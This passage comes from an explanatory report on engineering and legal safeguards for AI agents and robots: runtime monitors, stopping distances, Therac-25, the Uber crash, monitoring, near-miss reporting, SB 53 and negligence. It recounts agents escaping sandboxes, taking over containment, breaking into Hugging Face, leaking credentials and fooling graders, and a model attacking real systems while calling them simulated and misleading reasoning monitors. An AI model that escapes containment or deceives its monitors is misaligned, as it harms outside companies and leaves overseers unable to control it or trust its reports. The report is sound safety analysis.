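4. If not, the switch rejects the command and hands control to the backup.

The standards body ASTM set out a version for aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM calls the unverified part the complex function and the backup the recovery function. The monitor can track the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both. According to ASTM, manufacturers can use this method instead of proving the complex function safe at the design stage, or in addition to it.

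The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a drone's backup turns off the thrust and opens a parachute. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground with one preset manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. The Boeing 777 has a more capable backup, based on control rules that Boeing developed for the 747. Sha explains that the newer software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older rules can handle.

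Choosing when to switch is hard because a monitor that is too cautious will deploy the drone's parachute too often, and one that is too relaxed will act too late. The drone researchers used reinforcement learning to find the balance, which puts a learned component back into the safety mechanism. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that this is a problem because the monitor, switch and backup need stronger evidence of safety than the function they supervise. If deciding when to switch requires judgement under uncertainty, proving the monitor safe may be as hard as proving the controller safe.

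Sha lists three things to verify: that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite any fault the designers have allowed for. The first is the hardest to verify with an agent, as OpenAI found when its agents took over the package store that was part of their containment. An agent could take over a monitor in the same way if the monitor runs on the agent's computer, under an account the agent can use. One remedy in Sha's paper is to build the simple part into a separate programmable chip, where a fault in the operating system can't reach it.

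The design also needs a safe state to fall back on. A bench-top arm can usually just stop, but an arm supporting a patient can't safely let go, and stopping a pump may let a chemical reaction overheat.

### Speed, reaction time and stopping distance

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, give a formula for how far a robot must stay from a person:

d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

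Here d is the distance between them, v is the speed at which they approach each other, T is the delay between sensing the person and ordering a stop, and b is the arm's braking distance. The 1.5 adds a safety margin.

Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre a second towards someone standing still, the delay is 0.1 seconds, and the arm needs 0.2 metres to brake. The minimum distance is 1 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed more than triples the minimum distance.

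| Arm speed | Delay | Braking distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.0125 m | 0.04 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 m/s | 3 s | 0.2 m | 3.3 m |

The last row shows why the stop signal should not pass through a language model, which may take several seconds to answer. Huang and colleagues used a language model only at the design stage, to help turn the text of a safety standard into the formula. While the robot is running, ordinary code controls its speed, although an AI vision system supplies the distance. The robot runs at full speed when nobody is near, slows when someone approaches and stops if they come too close.

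The formula gives too short a distance when the person is also moving towards the arm. Suppose they walk at 1.6 metres a second. The closing speed is 2.6 metres a second, and the formula gives 2.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.56 metres. But the person keeps walking during the further 0.4 seconds the arm takes to brake, and would reach it while it was still moving at about 0.7 metres a second. Over the full half second, the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3, so the monitor needs a limit of at least 1.1 metres.

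At 2 metres a second, the same calculation gives about 2.4 metres. If the learned controller proposes that speed when someone is 1.5 metres away, the monitor rejects it, regardless of the purpose of the movement.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made only eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) attributed the accidents partly to AECL's decision to rely more on software for safety than it had in the earlier Therac-20. That machine had independent circuits to monitor the beam, and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine safe. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25.

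Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 gives unusually clear evidence for the rule. The Therac-20 had the same software error that led to deaths with the Therac-25 at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was hurt.

In its 1983 fault-tree safety analysis, AECL left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch design and claimed to have improved safety by five orders of magnitude. When the Tyler hospital reported its first overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible and suggested that the hospital had an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the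 machine back into service on April 7, 1986, but it overdosed another patient four days later.

The machine's own radiation sensors could not have corrected this belief, because the overdoses were so intense that they overwhelmed the sensors and caused them to indicate a low dose. A monitor has to work in the conditions it is meant to detect, which are often the ones its designers tested least.

In February 1987 the FDA told AECL that the machine needed a hardware interlock as well as corrected software. AECL eventually added one, along with a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new features would prevent another catastrophe. Leveson and Turner conclude that companies should not remove standard hardware interlocks when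 they add computer control. They thought other companies were increasingly removing them. Leveson's later article *The Therac-25* adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Using the car's data, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it never correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

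Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The delay gave the system time to rule out a false alarm and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if doing so could not prevent a crash, only make it less severe. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

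The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as an independent safeguard, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test with a dummy, Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

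These technical problems were solvable. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking system on. It also phased out the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. In a US federal court, a claimant generally can't use such later changes to prove negligence, but can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

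That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the main protection. According to the NTSB, Vasquez was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also wrote that people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier and rarely reviewed its videos of the remaining operator.

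The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. The county attorney who reviewed the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Meyer, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*, 2019). That does not mean Uber took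 reasonable care, because the test for criminal liability is stricter.

### Rules for robots and machinery

ISO revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The first part covers the robot and the second covers the complete installation, because adding a blade can make a safe arm dangerous. The new edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly, incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, and now covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

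ISO 10218 is voluntary, but the EU Machinery Regulation is binding and replaces the older Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It will require an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour, and it will require manufacturers to keep self-evolving machines within their defined task and movement space. A manufacturer can avoid the outside assessment by keeping learning out of the safety function, which gives it a commercial reason to do so.

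### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

On August 27, 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets AI agents operate physical equipment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reports that MHS works with other companies' models as well as Claude. It does not work with equipment that lacks a programming interface.

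Anthropic describes a driver, which is software between the agent and the device. The driver offers simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. The user describes the device in ordinary language, or answers an agent's questions about it, and the driver turns the information into a reference file. The file lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and "what safety limits will be enforced". For slow or very fast jobs, the agent can write a script that runs the devices without further reasoning.

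Anthropic's partners reported promising results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a type of drug-dosing experiment about three times faster. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that restored a laser's precise frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. These figures measure speed and reliability, but none of the published results include data on how often an agent attempted a command outside the limits or what happened when it did.

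At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors in a protein test came from foam in the samples, not a software bug. Anthropic says the model's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, and has promised more safety evaluations before it makes the standard open source.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no details of several basic security controls.

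| | What Anthropic describes | What the user has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A common format for reading and changing settings | Which devices and settings the agent may use |
| Device information | A reference file built from the user's description | Whether the description is correct |
| Safety limits | A list of limits in the file | What enforces them, and whether it works |
| Security | No details of authentication, permissions, network isolation, driver integrity or audit logs | All of these |
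| Physical judgement | A need for expert oversight | Who provides it, and when |

The limits are the most important row. If the device's own controller enforces a maximum speed, the arm will stay below that speed whatever command the agent sends. If only the driver enforces it, the limit depends on software that the agent may be able to change or bypass. If nothing enforces it, the limit holds only when the model follows the file. Anthropic does not say which of these applies, and this may differ between devices. A careful user would disconnect the agent, send the device a command slightly outside each limit under safe conditions, and see what, if anything, blocks it.

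TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that anyone who writes an MHS file limiting an arm's speed may have created a regulated safety component under the new EU rules. This is possible if something enforces the file. But a fixed speed limit does not learn, so the special assessment for self-evolving safety components probably would not apply.

### When the danger depends on meaning

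Limits on speed and distance work only when those measurements reveal the danger, which they often don't in a laboratory. Suppose an agent controls a machine that may move anywhere above a bench and dispense up to 50 millilitres at a time. Adding water to a container of bleach is harmless, but adding acid releases chlorine gas. The machine makes the same movements in both cases, so a monitor that checks only position, speed and volume will allow both.

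Bensalem and colleagues want separate checks on an agent's plan, surroundings and actions because each check needs information that becomes available at a different time. In their example, a care robot has to visit three residents' rooms. Checking the plan can reveal that the robot would disturb someone during rest hours, but finding out that one room is closed for a medical procedure requires current information, and detecting that the robot is going too fast requires measurements during the journey. They also cite a benchmark in which none of the sixteen agents tested scored above 60% for overall safety. The agents scored much lower for safe behaviour (30.4%) than for the safety of what they wrote (68.4%).

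Engineers can sometimes replace a judgement about meaning with a check that a simple mechanism can perform. A laboratory can keep acids and bleach in separate cabinets and give the machine access to only one cabinet at a time. It can also put a barcode on every bottle and have a separate program check each pair against a table of dangerous combinations. The table won't help if someone has mislabelled a bottle, or if the experiment produces a substance that isn't listed.

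A second AI model could review the plan and might detect a danger that the table misses. However, it would have the weakness that *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* identifies in complex monitors, and a copy of the same model might make the same mistake. The review is a worthwhile extra check, but the laboratory should assume that both models will sometimes be wrong when it chooses its ventilation and maximum volumes.

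## Testing, monitoring and stopping

Some failures remain possible however carefully engineers limit an agent's access, so the company has to decide whether they are rare enough to go ahead. Its main evidence is often a long series of tests without a failure, but such a record proves less than people tend to assume.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 runs.

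Anthropic's models broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator who ran 10,000 tests on equally dangerous models would have about a 65% chance of seeing no break-ins ((1 − 0.0000426)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.65).

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 6 in 141,006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 96% |
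| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 65% |
| 70,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 5% |

However, the runs were not independent. Anthropic reports that four of the six came from one evaluation and hit the same company. Counting those four as one event leaves three in 141,006, and the chance that 10,000 runs would miss the problem rises to 81%. Repeating one evaluation many times reveals little about the others. If an evaluator runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent misbehaves, the real sample size is 100. The upper bound is then 3% of scenarios, 100 times the bound from 10,000 independent runs.

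The value of a clean record also depends on whether anyone looked for failures. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers read one in ten of 10,000 transcripts and find no failures, the result supports the same upper bound on the failure rate as 1,000 fully reviewed runs.

Models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently than they would in real use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 1,000 of 10,000 clean runs then provide evidence about how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the bound rises to 0.3%. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if researchers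 told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

For the rarest failures, testing takes too long even under ideal conditions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined software whose failure could crash an aircraft. A common target for such systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. The calculated reliability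 is far higher if the programs are assumed to fail independently, but experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Testing whether the programs fail independently would also take too long.

Few AI agents need an extremely low rate of serious failures, and AI companies can run a very large number of tests. But a company that claims such a low rate can't base the claim on testing alone. It also needs a design feature that engineers can check directly, such as a sandbox with no network connection.

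### Releasing in stages

A company can keep collecting evidence after release if it limits the harm a failure could do. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a sample of 20 a week.

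The table assumes that reviewers find no errors and would recognise one if they saw it.

| Prescriptions reviewed | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing an error rate of 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3% | 61% |
| First 500 | 0.6% | 8% |
| One weekly sample of 20 | 14% | 90% |
| A year of weekly samples | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The first 100 reviews reveal little about uncommon errors, but they protect patients because the physician can stop a bad prescription. After that, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician finds the mistake. The weekly sample is better at measuring a stable error rate than at detecting a sudden change. If a software update made 5% of prescriptions wrong, the first week's sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one. Reviewing decisions also won't reveal a reaction that develops a month later unless somebody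 follows up with the patient.

This approach suits acne treatment because each decision is short and the list of treatments limits the damage. In Anthropic's incidents, each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, so nobody could have approved every step, and one run affected 15 outside systems. For an agent like that, widening access in stages makes more sense. A developer could start with saved web pages, then allow the agent to read live ones, and only later let it change anything. Before each stage, the developer should decide what result would prevent the agent from moving to the next.

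Circumstances can also change within a single run. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. He thinks staff should reassess the model's abilities and tools whenever something changes during a long task, and decide again whether to let it continue.

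### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For a hacking evaluation, the main claim might be that the agent won't affect anyone outside the company. This could rest on the claims that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect an attempt to leave, and that staff could stop the run in time. Evidence for the first of these might be the dated result of a connection test run from inside the sandbox.

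Reviewers have to judge how strong the evidence is that a repair has worked. OpenAI records that on July 6, about twelve hours after its rebuilt package store came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed. Agents reached the internet a day and a half later. Even if the attempts had been independent, three failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. OpenAI does not report whether anyone took the failures as a sign that the repair had worked.

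UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, uses a safety case to evaluate self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It lists topics the safety case must address, such as machine learning, maintenance and people near the vehicle, and it requires an independent assessment. Companies that follow it must also track safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true in service. For an agent, one indicator could be the number of requests to addresses outside its allowlist. UL 4600 does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate.

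Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence, so she would rather they looked for ways it could be unsafe. Her critics usually reply that a good reviewer looks for the gaps, but reviewers can fail too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

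Critics of UL 4600 add that a company largely decides how much risk is acceptable and need not publish its argument. Defenders reply that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and that a written argument gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. The defenders' point is good only if somebody does challenge the claims. A company could give a separate team the job of refuting its safety case and the power to delay the run.

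### Watching and stopping a run

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor what their agents do and the reasoning they write down as they work. Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it can also be misleading. When Anthropic tried new monitors on transcripts of its incidents, the ones that reviewed reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A company therefore needs at least one monitor that relies on observable facts, such as a connection to an outside address, whatever explanation the model gives.

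| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitors look for | Deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get past security, among other things | Aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access |
| Who gets the alert | Security and research staff, with round-the-clock paging for the most severe cases | A person, after the software has acted |
| Who can stop the run | The staff who receive the page | The software, which blocks the action and ends the task |
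| What happens if the alarm is unclear | Staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The task has already ended |

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. More importantly, responders who are uncertain should now lean towards stopping the run. On June 27, responders knew that agents were using the package store to reach other parts of the network, so they could not have dismissed the alarm as false and, under the new rule, should have paused the run.

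On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored passwords and keys. But half an hour can be too long. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board just 26 minutes after first extracting its internal settings. OpenAI is building software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers a page promptly.

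Anthropic's software acts faster but will sometimes end harmless runs. If it wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, then 141,006 runs would produce about 141 false alarms, compared with six real break-ins. Restarting 141 tests is a minor burden, but staff who see that 96% of alarms are false may start to ignore them. Anthropic had a similar problem when human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated warnings about some training tasks, which then stayed in use. A company could require a written reason for dismissing an alarm and have a second person check a sample of those decisions.

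If a model loses reward during training for setting off an alarm, it may learn to avoid the alarm without giving up the behaviour the alarm is meant to detect. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to reduce this incentive.

Anyone on call should be able to stop a run without asking permission, not only the researchers who need its results. Stopping by mistake usually wastes some time and computing power, which is less serious than the harm to outsiders that a run can cause if it is wrongly allowed to continue. Restarting should require approval from someone outside the team. OpenAI is still working out who decides when to pause a run, notify affected companies and restart.

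Before a restart, staff should be able to explain what happened and show that the repair works against variations of the original failure. They should also test the alarm and the stop command. OpenAI could not have given such an explanation on July 7, because the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing on the message board. Staff should also clean up what the agents left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

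OpenAI now sets conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review for each type of work before it re-enables a model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. Anthropic restarted its internal cybersecurity evaluations after adding the new monitor, searching recent transcripts and moving high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

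### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. If one sandbox escape in 20 leads to a break-in, a company that records every escape collects data roughly 20 times as fast as one that records only break-ins.

People in US aviation learned the value of sharing this evidence from a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers report to NASA, which removes their names before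 sharing what it has learned. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

Chemical companies have a stricter duty to investigate. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule, a plant that handles highly hazardous chemicals must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. The plant must start the investigation within 48 hours, write a report, record how it dealt with each recommendation and keep the report for five years.

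A comparable rule for AI testing would have applied to OpenAI by May 26, when an internal team saw forbidden internet access, and again on June 27. It would have required OpenAI to repair the package store and also investigate why the agents were looking for a way out. Sharing the findings might also have helped other developers. Anthropic found its open connection only because OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look.

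Companies worry that a written report of a near miss will help someone sue them later. The concern is reasonable, and aviation regulators responded to it by offering confidentiality and limited protection from penalties in return for prompt reports. AI developers have no equivalent system. Such a system would also need to protect outsiders. If an AI agent enters another company's servers, that company needs to know at once, even if the regulator keeps the report confidential.

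### What the law requires companies to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, at least as the state interpreted it. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
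- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply to an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, but only where they risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nobody was killed or injured in the intrusion, and no published account suggests losses on that scale.

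The fourth category comes closest. The law excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception. That exclusion is narrower than KQED reported when it said the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure hacking ability. A regulator could therefore have considered whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that agents had tried to fool its automated graders, but it found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials concluded that the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold.

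SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary covers assessments, so a developer could submit one without describing a particular near miss. The public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a public records request.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was closer to a near-miss rule. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a critical failure of technical controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier one. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion did not increase the risk of a catastrophe, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries alone.

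OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. What happened to Hugging Face fits that description. But only the developer would learn what the monitoring found unless the law also required a report.

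In September, Governor Newsom of California signed a law to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks (*Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). In the order, issued on September 18, he told state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement like one in a bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In early December he was planning another order to help agencies prepare for AI safety laws before they pass, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

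The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so a break-in can qualify even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear whether the July intrusion qualified, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and most of the agents ran on the unreleased prototype. A regulator would have a stronger case for requiring a report on the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released to the public.

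## Duty, foreseeability and causation

A regulator may learn of a break-in through reporting laws, but those laws don't compensate the company whose servers the agents entered. To recover its losses in negligence, that company would first have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care.

### Users, bystanders and strangers

Users normally have a contract with the developer, which can limit what the developer owes them. A bystander hurt by a customer's robot or a stranger whose server an AI agent breaks into has no such contract and relies on the general duty of care. US courts disagree about how foreseeable the risk to a particular claimant must be.

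The disagreement goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railroad guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote.

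Abungu finds that state courts now take three approaches to duty. Oregon's courts effectively presume a duty. Iowa's and Nebraska's also start from a presumption but can set it aside for policy reasons. New York's courts examine the facts of each case, including the relationship between the parties. The approach matters because judges decide whether there was a duty, so a claimant can lose before a jury hears any evidence of carelessness. In California, where plaintiffs filed the main suits over the 2026 incidents, everyone owes reasonable care by default, and judges make exceptions only for whole categories of conduct.

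Developers have a stronger argument that they owed no duty when a human criminal directly harmed the victim. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could not make the same argument about the attack on Hugging Face, because its own agents carried it out during a test OpenAI was running.

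### Purely financial loss

Even where there is a duty, it may not cover the loss. People who suffer an injury or property damage can usually recover the financial losses that follow from it, but those who lose only money usually can't recover it in negligence. After a gas leak near Los Angeles that lasted almost four months, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. If they could, it would be hard to explain why their suppliers, and their suppliers' employees, could not.

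Courts make exceptions for some special relationships, such as the one between a restaurant and a contractor whose slow renovation disrupts the restaurant's business. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but the attack was unrelated to OpenAI's account.

| Hugging Face's possible losses | Prospects in negligence |
|---|---|
| Damaged servers or deleted files | Best, though a court would have to treat data as property |
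| Staff time spent investigating and replacing credentials | Doubtful without property damage |
| Customers who leave | Poor without property damage |
| Copying of private code | Doubtful, because Hugging Face still has the original |

In a 2003 California case, Intel sued a former employee for interfering with its computers by sending critical emails to thousands of its staff. Intel lost because the emails had neither damaged nor slowed the computers, and the time employees spent on the emails did not count as harm to the computers. Hugging Face would have a better case than Intel, since agents gained administrator access to its machines, but it would still need to show that this damaged or impaired them. As for the copied code, Ritti (2026) asks in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* whether developers could be liable under intellectual property law for what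 their agents take.

European countries differ on liability for purely financial loss. French courts can award damages for it under the ordinary rule on fault, whereas Germany's main negligence provision protects listed interests such as health and property, and generally excludes purely financial loss.

### The developer's argument from unpredictability

Foreseeability comes up again when a court considers breach and causation. A developer could argue as follows:

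1. A company is liable in negligence only for harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen.
2. An open-ended agent finds its own methods, so nobody could have foreseen what this one did.
3. Therefore the company is not liable.

A critic can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because the legal test is whether the harm was foreseeable, and the second premise is about the agent's act. A company may be unable to predict how an agent will leave a sandbox and still know that an agent that gets out could break into somebody's computer.

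Existing law mostly supports the critic. When judging breach, courts don't require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two equally drunk friends drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they created the same risks. Courts look more closely at how the harm came about when they decide whether it was too remote, though they still accept some unusual chains of events. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

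Some academic work supports the developer's argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could predict what an AI system's builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that nobody can know which precautions will prevent an unpredictable harm. But a sandbox with no outside connection blocks every attack the agent could make over the internet, whatever its method.

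### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability that they created. His argument draws on work by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about abstraction, the practice of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. For example, the designer of a coffee machine can treat it as something that turns water and beans into coffee, without considering where the beans come from. Deciding what to leave out also means deciding who is responsible for it.

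Abungu says AI developers gave up some predictability for performance when they chose huge neural networks over simpler models that people can inspect. They did so again when they chose reinforcement learning, which leaves a system to find its own strategy.

He considers the objection that opacity is inherent in such complex systems, and replies that developers chose the complexity. He also considers the objection that companies spend heavily on making models easier to understand, and replies that they still put performance first. It is also no defence that the whole industry builds AI this way, because courts can find an industry's custom careless.

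His reply about complexity doesn't fully support his argument. No simple, inspectable model can do what a modern coding agent does, so the realistic alternative is often to have no agent. Choosing a complex model may make it fair for the developer to pay for the harm, but it doesn't make the harm easier to foresee, so his argument resembles the case for strict liability. His argument is stronger for choices about the model's surroundings, since OpenAI could have tested the same model without a package store shared by many runs.

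Abungu proposes three things for cases in which an autonomous agent causes personal injury:

- Courts should keep existing rules that already help claimants, such as Oregon's presumption of a duty.
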